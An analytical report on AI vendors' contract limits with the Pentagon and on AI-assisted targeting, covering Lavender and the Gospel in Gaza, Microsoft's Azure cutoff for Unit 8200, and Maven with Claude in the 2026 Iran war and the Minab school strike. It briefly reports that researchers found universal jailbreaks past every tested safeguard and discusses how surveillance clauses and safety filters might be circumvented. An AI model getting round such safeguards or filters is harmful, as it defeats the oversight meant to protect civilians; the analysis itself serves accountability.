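Purchased data was also the main obstacle in the Anthropic talks. The New York Times, as quoted by Transformer, reported that Anthropic was willing to let the NSA use Claude on material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), but wanted a binding promise about unclassified commercial data. Michael objected that the company wanted to keep the Pentagon from using any public database. Three days after those talks collapsed, the Pentagon accepted an OpenAI clause that names commercially acquired data. A Pentagon official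 told Axios this proved that the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". The Pentagon may also read the clause narrowly enough to give up little.

### Location data on a million Americans

Suppose an analyst at a combatant command has a file from a data broker with phone locations for a million Americans. The analyst gives it to a model and asks who visited a particular mosque and where else those people go.

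Anthropic's exclusion for mass surveillance of Americans would forbid this on any ordinary reading. But US law does not define mass surveillance, so Anthropic wanted an explicit promise about commercial data.

OpenAI's February text would probably allow the search. The Pentagon could argue that commercially available information is not "private", and that monitoring with any limit, such as a stated foreign intelligence purpose, is not "unconstrained".

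The March text is much better because it treats the ban as covering "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased personal data. An analyst who chooses a file of Americans and asks about their movements is acting deliberately. But the Pentagon might start with a foreign data set that includes some Americans. Laperruque cites US Special Operations Command, which bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1 percent of them were Americans, the file covered 980,000 Americans whom nobody had set out to track.

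Even when a file covers only Americans, a determined lawyer could find ways around the clause. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, played an "evil" Pentagon lawyer in remarks that thezvi reproduces. In that role, he argued that FISA defines surveillance as intercepting communications, so analysing records the government has already bought would not count. He also argued that "tracking" and "monitoring" imply persistence, so a single query about who went to a mosque in Tulsa would not count either. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but he still thought the clause would go beyond existing law if the Pentagon acted in good faith. Bullock also called it a significant improvement in surveillance protections, but warned that nobody could be sure without the full contract.

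OpenAI says the Pentagon has affirmed that its intelligence agencies won't use the service without a new agreement, so the NSA would not be able to run the search itself. Laperruque asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run it instead. San Francisco's police used the same workaround when they asked neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them.

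Google's terms would not prevent the analyst's search. The phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" comes at the end of the sentence, so it may apply to surveillance as well as weapons, and an analyst reading the results is a form of oversight. Even a search without any oversight would not breach the clause, because it uses only "should not". Under xAI's terms, as far as outsiders know, the analyst needs only a Pentagon lawyer who considers the search lawful.

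### A ranked list of strike targets

If a model ranks 200 strike targets and an officer approves them in batches of 50, taking ten minutes over the whole list, the officer spends an average of three seconds on each target.

All the texts appear to allow this, including Anthropic's. Its exclusion covers fully autonomous weapons, but here an officer approves each batch before anyone fires. OpenAI's clause bars its models from controlling autonomous weapons independently and from taking over high-stakes decisions that "require approval by a human decisionmaker". The officer gives that approval, and the clause sets no minimum standard for how carefully the officer must review each batch. OpenAI's public red line against "high-stakes automated decisions" comes closer to ruling this out, because a decision approved in three seconds may be effectively automated, but its contract ties that promise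 to existing rules. The March additions do not deal with weapons.

Google's clause is the only one that mentions "target selection", but Bullock thinks its wording is not binding. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, says "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person between identifying a target and ordering the strike. Approving targets in batches would be more than that standard requires. The law of war still requires the officer to take feasible precautions to spare civilians, whichever model the Pentagon uses.

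Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to enact a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). The group warns that an operator becomes a rubber stamp without at least a few seconds to think. If the rule also covered ranked lists, the officer would need about 17 minutes rather than ten. That would prevent the fastest approvals, but five seconds is still too short to check the intelligence behind a target.

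### OpenAI's replies to its critics

Besides the contract's wording, OpenAI relies on supplying its models only through the cloud, arguing that fully autonomous weapons need a model running on the device itself. *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers on Astral Codex Ten, replies that a model in a data centre could steer a drone remotely, as human pilots do. A remote link can fail or be jammed, so the cloud-only rule does exclude drones that must find targets on their own after losing contact. The rule would not affect the location search or the target list, since both can run in a data centre.

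Cloud supply may give OpenAI an advantage over Anthropic, which could not see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model after delivery. OpenAI says it runs and can update its own safety layer, including classifiers (software that detects forbidden requests), and can independently check that nobody crosses its red lines. Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks this may be the most meaningful protection on offer because it can stop a use as it happens. In the abstract of a longer paper, Tillipman (2026) suggests that such control may restrict the Pentagon more than the contract terms Anthropic wanted.

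OpenAI has published no clause that settles whether its control over the safety layer or the Pentagon's right to "all lawful purposes" would prevail if the layer blocked a lawful use. Hegseth's strategy calls for models free of vendors' usage constraints, and the D.C. Circuit has since held that training a model to decline tasks can make its supplier a security risk. Altman told staff he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough that the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", which suggests he was counting on goodwill as well as a contractual right. The Pentagon could also get around the filters. Transformer cites the UK's AI Security Institute, whose researchers said they could find universal jailbreaks, or ways past the safeguards, for every system they tested.

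To block the location search, a classifier would have to detect that a list of coordinates belongs to Americans. That is feasible when the points are in Tulsa but harder when the file covers the whole world. A filter that refused to rank targets would be easier to build, but OpenAI has not said that it would block that use, and its contract seems to allow it.

Cleared staff are the weakest safeguard. The February amendment places OpenAI's engineers with the military to help it use the system, not to oversee its use. A national security law expert consulted for the guest post doubted that the engineers would have a meaningful part in sensitive operations. Altman told employees that they "do not get to make operational decisions". An engineer might still notice an abuse and report it to the company. The redacted oversight section could give staff more power, but OpenAI has not said that it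 does.

Finally, OpenAI replies that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so a later change in the law would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. It cites the Pentagon's weapons directive dated 25 January 2023, but in a sentence about testing. The clause on human control refers to what "Department policy requires", with no date, and the general permission covers all uses "consistent with applicable law". The expert consulted for the guest post was very sceptical that the limits would stay the same if the law changed. In June, Trump ordered an update to the directive. If the new version required less human control, OpenAI would need an undisclosed clause or a favourable court ruling to hold the Pentagon to the old one.

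### Remedies after a breach

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the Pentagon broke it. Tillipman points out that termination would come too late to prevent the misuse and would withdraw the whole service. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money later. "Other transaction" agreements offer only the remedies that the parties negotiated, and OpenAI has not disclosed which remedies it has. The government also might not accept a termination. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had tried to withdraw Claude, the administration would have used its powers to keep it until a replacement was ready.

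Hegseth's claim that vendors have no business limiting lawful use is not an established rule of US procurement. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that limits on government use depend on the type of purchase and what the parties negotiate. But some critics of the Pentagon do not want companies to set these limits. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that decisions about targeting and safeguards are a state's obligation. Tillipman reaches a similar conclusion from procurement law. A contract binds only the parties that signed it, and they can change it quickly, as OpenAI and the Pentagon did when they rewrote theirs in a weekend.

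By March 2026 the government had also moved to extend its standard beyond the armed forces. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had proposed a clause requiring suppliers to allow any lawful government use. The clause would bar AI systems from refusing a task because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", so a safety layer like OpenAI's could put the supplier in breach of contract whenever it blocked a lawful request.

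## Human review of AI-generated targets in Gaza

None of the AI companies' known limits on weapons would clearly rule out a strike on a target that software proposed and an officer approved. Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented case of what that approval can involve in practice. The war began after a Hamas-led attack on southern Israel killed about 1,200 people on 7 October 2023.

The Israeli military's directives require an analyst to verify each target independently. They express the norm that a person decides each attack, though they are not strictly a red line because they are internal orders rather than public pledges. Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists that deciding on an attack often took seconds in the first weeks of the war.

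### From data to a proposed target

The Israeli military used one AI system, the Gospel, to propose buildings as targets and another, Lavender, to mark people. On 2 November 2023 it acknowledged using the Gospel. Later that month, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* described the system, drawing on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence services. *Expedient or Reckless?*, by the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott, suggests that the software probably proposes an address when satellite images, phone data and informants' reports repeatedly link it to one militant. In Gaza, that address is likely to be his family's home.

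The Gospel's main advantage was speed. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military had at times found only 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the software produced 100 a day. By 10 November 2023 Israel had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, up from at most about 120 a day in the 2014 war. The military said the Gospel helped it reduce civilian casualties, while critics cited in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) called the system unproven.

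In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call, revealed the Israeli military's Lavender software in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham. The military trained the software on data about known members of Hamas's military wing and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Lavender learned which characteristics they shared, then searched for them in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target.

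Nobody has published Lavender's inputs. +972 Magazine attributes a 2021 book about a similar "target machine" to the commander of Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit that developed Lavender. The book's examples of suspicious characteristics include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People in a war zone also change phones and addresses for reasons unrelated to Hamas.

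Another system, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home. Officers told Abraham that the air force then bombed the house, usually at night, and saved its more expensive guided bombs for more important targets.

### The officers' account and the military's denial

Abraham's evidence comes from six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with these systems during the war. Not all six made every claim.

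| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four officers |
| It was about 90 percent accurate | Officers describing the military's own check of several hundred random names |
| Review took about 20 seconds per person | One officer, whom Abraham calls B. |
| Officers could kill 15 or 20 civilians per junior militant | Two officers, who gave different figures |

The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) drew on the same six people, so it does not independently confirm their accounts. Meyer (2024) noted in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war* that Fortune could not verify those accounts.

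The officers also disagreed about timing. Abraham reports that the military approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. But one officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two and ended mainly to save munitions. Another said the tracking system did not include everyone Lavender had marked until a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, far fewer people may have died after a 20-second check than the figure of 37,000 suggests.

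The Israeli military (IDF) denied most of this. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said it used no AI system that tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist, and that it assessed civilian harm for each target.

In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science and AI centre in Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, explained how software found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said, adding that people made the final decisions. He did not name Lavender, and the lecture doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each name. But his account makes the military's denial that it uses predictive software hard to believe.

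Elliott thinks the military mostly describes how the process is supposed to work, while the officers mostly describe what happened under pressure. Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan give a more favourable account, in which legal advisers and senior intelligence officers examine the software's suggestions in a "target room" and sometimes reject them.

Elliott tested this against the military's public figures. Israel announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of bombing, or 36 an hour. He estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were on shift at any time, which would have given them about 17 minutes per target if they had reviewed every one. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected that review by a lawyer is good practice but not always possible, and that Elliott relied too readily on unnamed sources. The figures also predate the reported approval of Lavender's lists, so they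 are evidence of haste in general, not of Lavender's effect.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can settle the facts unless the military gives outsiders access to its systems. It finds the officers' account more likely because there were so many strikes. It adds that a database linking people to militant groups still supports targeting decisions, whatever the military calls it.

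### What 20 seconds per person adds up to

At 20 seconds each, one officer working 40 hours a week could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five weeks. If 10 percent of the names were wrong, the list included 3,700 people who were not militants.

These totals are rough. The list reached 37,000 only at its peak, and there is no public count of how many people on it the military attacked. The error rate also comes from a small sample. If the military checked 300 names, sampling error alone means the true rate could have been anywhere from about 6.6 to 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000.

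The error rate also depends on the threshold, because lowering it adds people with lower scores, who are more likely to be civilians. Before the war, the US and Israel estimated that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members, according to the Guardian. Even if Lavender had found all of them, a list of 37,000 would have included at least 7,000 other people, or 19 percent. Some were probably Islamic Jihad fighters, whom the estimate leaves out, and the estimate may have been too low. Still, the error rate at the peak could easily have been higher than 10 percent.

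The check the officers described would have caught few of these mistakes. They listened to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This would have spared women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not men, such as a police officer, a militant's cousin or someone with the same name as a militant. B. said the most common mistake happened when militants gave their phones to a son, a brother or a stranger.

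A more careful review would have been slow but possible. At an hour per name, 300 analysts working 12-hour shifts could have reviewed the whole list in a little over ten days. Kochavi had said the military's targeting centre had hundreds of staff, though they also had other work. Even an hour is probably much less than officers used to spend on a suspected commander, when they cross-checked the evidence and a legal adviser signed off. Much of the time pressure came from the decision to treat every junior member of Hamas's military wing as a target at once.

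### Keeping the rule and losing its purpose

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's proposal without looking for reasons to reject it. RUSI suggests it as one likely cause of the short checks, along with fatigue and pressure to approve targets. Nobody is known to have tested Israeli officers for it, and by their own accounts orders mattered at least as much. After the sample showed Lavender to be 90 percent accurate, sources said, the military expected officers to treat its output almost as an order and did not require them to check the underlying intelligence. An officer who checked anyway would have found the software right about nine times in ten, which makes checking feel like a waste of time. B. said superiors also shouted at them to bring more targets.

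Some officers defended the method. One said that verifying a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time, and that in war "you're willing to take the margin of error". B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A consistent score might indeed restrain an officer who wants revenge, but the officers describe the military using the scores mainly to find more people to attack.

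Commanders could also loosen the process without changing the requirement for human approval. On days with too few targets, B. said, the military attacked people with lower scores. When the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to flag police and civil defence workers. Another officer added about 1,200 names to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of strikes had fallen. B. said the military permitted 15 civilian deaths per junior militant in the first week, then lowered the limit to five, which made it hard to bomb a man whose whole family was at home, and later raised it again.

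A person may have approved every one of these strikes, as the directives require. If the officers are right, the military reinterpreted its rule so that listening to a voice could count as an "independent examination".

### What the law of war requires

The law of war sets no minimum time for approving a target, but it requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. This duty appears in the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Israel never joined, but lawyers widely regard the duty as binding on all states. Attackers must also take feasible precautions to spare civilians, and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

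The IDF says it follows these rules. It also argues that members of an organised armed group are lawful targets, and one of Abraham's sources, who criticised the bombing policy, agreed. The legal dispute is therefore about whether officers did enough to establish that a man was a militant, and about the harm to other people in his house.

How much review is feasible depends on the circumstances. Cox pointed out that soldiers who are defending troops or striking a fleeting target cannot fully assess it. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October, so the main danger came from rockets, and he doubted that all the sites it struck were active launchers. A junior militant asleep at home is rarely an urgent threat. A 20-second review looks very hard to justify when the military could usually have waited a day and checked.

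Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, objected to a fixed allowance for civilian deaths. She told the Guardian that 15 civilian deaths might sometimes be proportionate, but "You can't just set a tolerable number for a category of targets". US commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan also worked with numerical limits. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, said the limit for a low-level commander was typically zero, and that he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians. Limits of that kind determine when an officer must ask a superior, whereas the allowance that Abraham's sources describe let officers avoid judging whether a particular target justified 15 civilian deaths. The IDF denies that it assessed proportionality by category.

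Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because officers chose the thresholds and approved the strikes. A ban on fully autonomous weapons would therefore not have prevented the military from using it this way. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch said that how the military used these systems came down to "human decisions".

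### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft enforced a red line against the Israeli military over surveillance, not targeting. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Sources described "a million calls an hour" and said the unit had used the calls to identify bombing targets in Gaza, according to Arab News' *Israel’s Unit 8200 used Microsoft cloud* (2025). The Associated Press had already found that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted material, which it could compare with its own AI targeting systems, according to Fortune.

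Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. In May 2025, before the Guardian's report, Microsoft (2025) announced that a review, including interviews with dozens of employees, had found no breach by the Israeli defence ministry and no evidence that Microsoft's technology had harmed people in Gaza. The company conceded that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the report, it hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate.

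On 25 September 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services" used by a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense, including some cloud storage and AI tools. Smith wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that investigators had reviewed Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages without opening the customer's files. They found evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments.

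Microsoft's first review missed a breach that the company found only after a leak. It could then act because the recordings were on its own cloud. Anthropic had no such power over the copies of Claude that the Pentagon had installed.

Microsoft suspended only some services. It kept its cybersecurity work and went on supplying the ministry with software, Azure and AI translation. The digital rights group EFF complained that Microsoft had not disclosed exactly which services it had suspended. Microsoft's terms also require customers to have people oversee their use of AI, but the company has not published a finding on whether Unit 8200 did so.

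Intelligence sources said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the IDF responded to the newspaper's request for comment. If the unit moved the data, Microsoft kept its own services out of the surveillance but did not stop it.

Microsoft announced the end of its inquiry on 4 June 2026 (Davies and Abraham, 2026, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*). Covington's findings had not changed. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promised stricter reviews before signing national security contracts and more oversight of employees who hold foreign governments' security clearances. It had also opened a channel for staff to report misuse anonymously.

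The Decoder noted that the summary did not mention the departures at Microsoft's Israeli branch. The branch's head, Alon Haimovich, had left in May, and Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* attributed his departure directly to the review's findings. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties has also asked Ireland's data protection regulator to act against Microsoft, alleging that the company's processing of the calls "facilitated war crimes". Microsoft's European headquarters are in Ireland, so the regulator could examine the stored calls under EU privacy law, regardless of Microsoft's own terms.

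## AI-assisted targeting in the US war with Iran

Outsiders know how Israel reviews AI-generated targets mainly from anonymous officers, whose accounts the military disputes. The Pentagon has been more open about its targeting software, which it has demonstrated in public. It used the software heavily in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. It has disclosed much less about a strike that morning that hit a primary school in the city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

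### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's main software for finding and striking targets. Palantir now builds the system, which grew out of Project Maven, the drone video programme that Google gave up after its staff protested. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the system works, drawing on Pentagon demonstrations, Palantir documents and a book by Katrina Manson.

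Maven first combines data on a single map. In 2024 Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed the system data from 179 sources. Maven can combine drone video, radar, intercepted communications and documents, which analysts used to collect from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said analysts once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

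Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search the drone and satellite feeds and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An analyst then confirms or rejects the label. Once a user selects a target, Maven ranks the aircraft or other units that could attack it and compares how long each would take, how far away it is and how much fuel it would need. The user picks a unit, orders the strike in the same program and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this process used to take eight or nine systems.

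Maven can also propose targets. Palantir brought Anthropic's Claude into its software for classified networks in late 2024. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders have since been able to ask for lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can review damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes.

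Because Claude is a language model, analysts can question the system in ordinary English and have it work through documents. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of computer-vision detections and find patterns over time. An unnamed official told her that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. This estimate does not measure accuracy.

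A person therefore gives approval at two points inside Maven, when confirming a label and when ordering the strike. Fixed sites such as bases are supposed to get more checks. According to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), Central Command keeps a list of these sites, compiled over decades and open to scrutiny by military lawyers, and reviewers look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before an attack.

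### Target numbers

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Maven's help. CSIS says this was ten times what was possible before the system existed, which implies a previous limit of about 100 a day, but CSIS does not name the earlier campaign it is using for comparison. Klare reports that on 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites and 1,500 air defence targets. That is about 340 a day, a third of the opening rate and somewhat below the 430 a day that Israel reported for its first 35 days in Gaza.

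Software is probably only part of the reason for the first day's total. Bases and radar stations don't move, so planners can prepare strikes on them long before a war starts. The number of aircraft and missiles in range also limits how many targets they can hit. A fair test of the software's effect would compare the opening day with that of an earlier American campaign of similar size against a similar enemy.

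In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". The exercises only weakly support that, because matching the old cell's output does not show that 20 people would notice as many mistakes as 2,000.

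### Claude's reported role in the strikes

The war began the day after Trump gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Claude, which then powered all of Maven's language-model functions. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that connecting other models to classified systems took a lot of work and that the department would never again be "single-threaded" on one model.

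Reports differ on what Claude did in the strikes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude "suggested roughly 1,000 targets on day one", a figure taken from earlier press reports. CSIS says only that Maven as a whole helped with that number of targets. Albergotti's sources described a smaller role for Claude, scanning and summarising documents whose contents then went into Maven. He wrote that language models were a long way from being able to make targeting decisions.

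These descriptions may refer to different tasks by different users. An analyst could ask Claude to summarise the files on 50 sites and list the most important ones, and the answer would be both a summary and a proposed target list. The Pentagon has not published a record of what its staff asked Claude or how they used the answers, so the claim that Claude chose 1,000 targets is weakly supported.

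Neither of Anthropic's red lines clearly ruled out these uses, since Claude Gov's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and officers ordered the strikes. Removing Claude would probably not take language models out of targeting, because the Pentagon has signed up other suppliers. However, CSIS could not establish which of their models, if any, would go into Maven.

### The strike on the Minab school

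The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood in the same walled compound as a base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force. The building once belonged to the base, which fenced it off for use as a school more than a decade ago. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. on 28 February, a school day, and staff called parents to collect their children, according to a reconstruction by the news agency AP (2026). Many children were still waiting when the missiles struck.

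A teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at around 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that documents civilian deaths. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved some pupils between the strikes to the prayer room, which the second missile also hit.

Within two weeks, US investigators had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible, according to officials cited by Michigan Public (2026) and The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that two American cruise missiles had hit the school, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

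| Source | Deaths reported |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 168 |
| Michigan Public, March | At least 165 |
| The Intercept, March | At least 175 |
| Minab's prosecutor, April, per Airwars | 156, including 120 pupils |
| UN mission, September, per EconoTimes | 157, including 123 children |
| Airwars, updated October | At least 157, including 123 children |

Airwars' figure of 157 is the best documented, because it identified everyone it counted by name from independent sources. The higher numbers date from the first weeks, when rescuers could not identify many of the bodies, and the prosecutor later lowered his own count from 168 to 156. Some reports attribute a figure of 178 to the UN mission, but that total includes a second strike on the same day, in the city of Lamerd.

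### The outdated record

The UN mission found that the school was the intended point of impact and ruled out both a stray missile and damage from an attack on the neighbouring base, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The error was in the Pentagon's records, which still listed the building as a military facility.

An American analyst had noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The Los Angeles Times found, according to The Decoder, that the tool was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. The New York Times reported that the images they relied on were seven years old.

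Public information could have exposed the error. Satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But Albergotti's sources said that reviewers who looked at a current image without comparing it to an older one had little reason to doubt the file. US doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the intelligence behind a target. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

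### What AI contributed

In March, officials told the New York Times that the mistake at Minab was probably "human error in wartime" and unlikely to have come from new technology. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided it, since software can compare old and new images or search the internet far faster than a person. The legal scholar Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, grouped it with earlier American errors, including a 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility that killed at least 42 people.

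Later reporting attributed a larger role to AI. Bloomberg interviewed people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. According to EconoTimes' summary, it found that Maven had included the school among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that took hours in earlier wars had taken minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

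The two accounts are compatible. People left the wrong label in the database years before the war, Maven carried it into a list of recommendations, and officers trusted the list. Both rely on unnamed sources, but Bloomberg's were close to the review and spoke after it had gathered more evidence, so Albergotti's conclusion that blaming AI "turned out to be wrong" now looks too strong. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) had already made the argument that best fits the later evidence, which is that AI can amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgment, even when it did not create the faulty intelligence.

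The United States might have bombed the school even without Maven, because the same wrong entry could have passed through a slower process. But a slower process would have given someone more time to check the entry, or left a minor base off the first day's list. Nobody outside the Pentagon has enough information to know whether Maven made the difference.

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites a September Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also consult more public information and apply stricter checks before a strike. These changes suggest that the version in use in February did little to verify the records it received. Maven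 still cannot correct an outdated entry in the official database.

Image recognition may not be reliable enough for all of this work. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The models have probably improved since then. The figures measure object recognition in general, whereas the failure at Minab began with a written record.

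### The Pentagon's unpublished investigation

The Pentagon opened its formal investigation in March and intended to interview everyone from the planners to the crews who carried out the strike. By early July investigators had finished much of the work, and Central Command was reviewing the results. Hegseth said he would release them "when the appropriate time is right". Trump said he had not read the report and added, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, came closest to an official admission when he testified that the attack on the school "correlated" with an American strike.

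Members of Congress demanded on 13 July that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). That month, CNN reported that the military had delayed an intelligence review connected with the strike (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). In October, senior officials were reported to be planning to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections (Common Dreams, 2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). As of early December, after the elections, the Pentagon does not appear to have published them. By contrast, it accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

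The UN mission found reasonable grounds to regard the strike as an indiscriminate attack, which is a war crime. The finding is not legally binding. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which appointed the mission, and the State Department said it gave the mission's report no credibility.

### Whether a person really decides

Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) quotes Cooper as saying, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Pentagon officials also say that Maven cannot select or remove targets by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision at Minab, though this was his own assessment and not a finding.

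Critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike, but they object that the approval may mean little. Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House, warned that it "could end up just being a mere formality" because of automation bias. Even Jack Shanahan, the retired general who was Project Maven's founding director, sees a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

Cooper and Amaral could both be right, because Cooper is describing who has the authority and Amaral is describing how people use it. The Pentagon could supply most of the evidence needed to judge how people use it. Users confirm and order strikes in the same program, Maven, so it probably records when each person opened a file and when they approved it. Those times would show whether anyone had a realistic chance to object.

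Review time alone would be a poor measure, because staff looked at the Minab building several times over seven years and more hours with the same old file would not have helped them. A more useful measure would be how often reviewers consulted a source that Maven had not already used, such as a recent photograph or an online map.

Rejection rates are also hard to interpret. Suppose officers reject 2 percent of Maven's proposals. If 2 percent of the proposals are wrong, the officers may be catching every mistake, but if 10 percent are wrong, they are missing at least four out of five. To find the true error rate, independent analysts would have to examine a random sample of the 13,000 targets from the first 38 days. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 wrongly chosen sites. The military could also add known civilian sites to the lists during exercises and count how many the reviewers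 caught.

### Cuts to civilian harm staff

The clearest public evidence concerns staffing. In late 2022 Congress directed the Pentagon to create the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Hegseth cut the center sharply but did not abolish it. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals, churches and mosques. A former Pentagon official said the bombing was a natural result of those cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

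Bloomberg found that civilian harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the strike, and linked their absence to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. The specialists might also have missed the school. Bryant says that when he worked at the Pentagon, it was well known that the no-strike list was out of date, so the problem predates at least some of the cuts. But updating the list was the office's job, and a current list should have included a school that had been open for over a decade.

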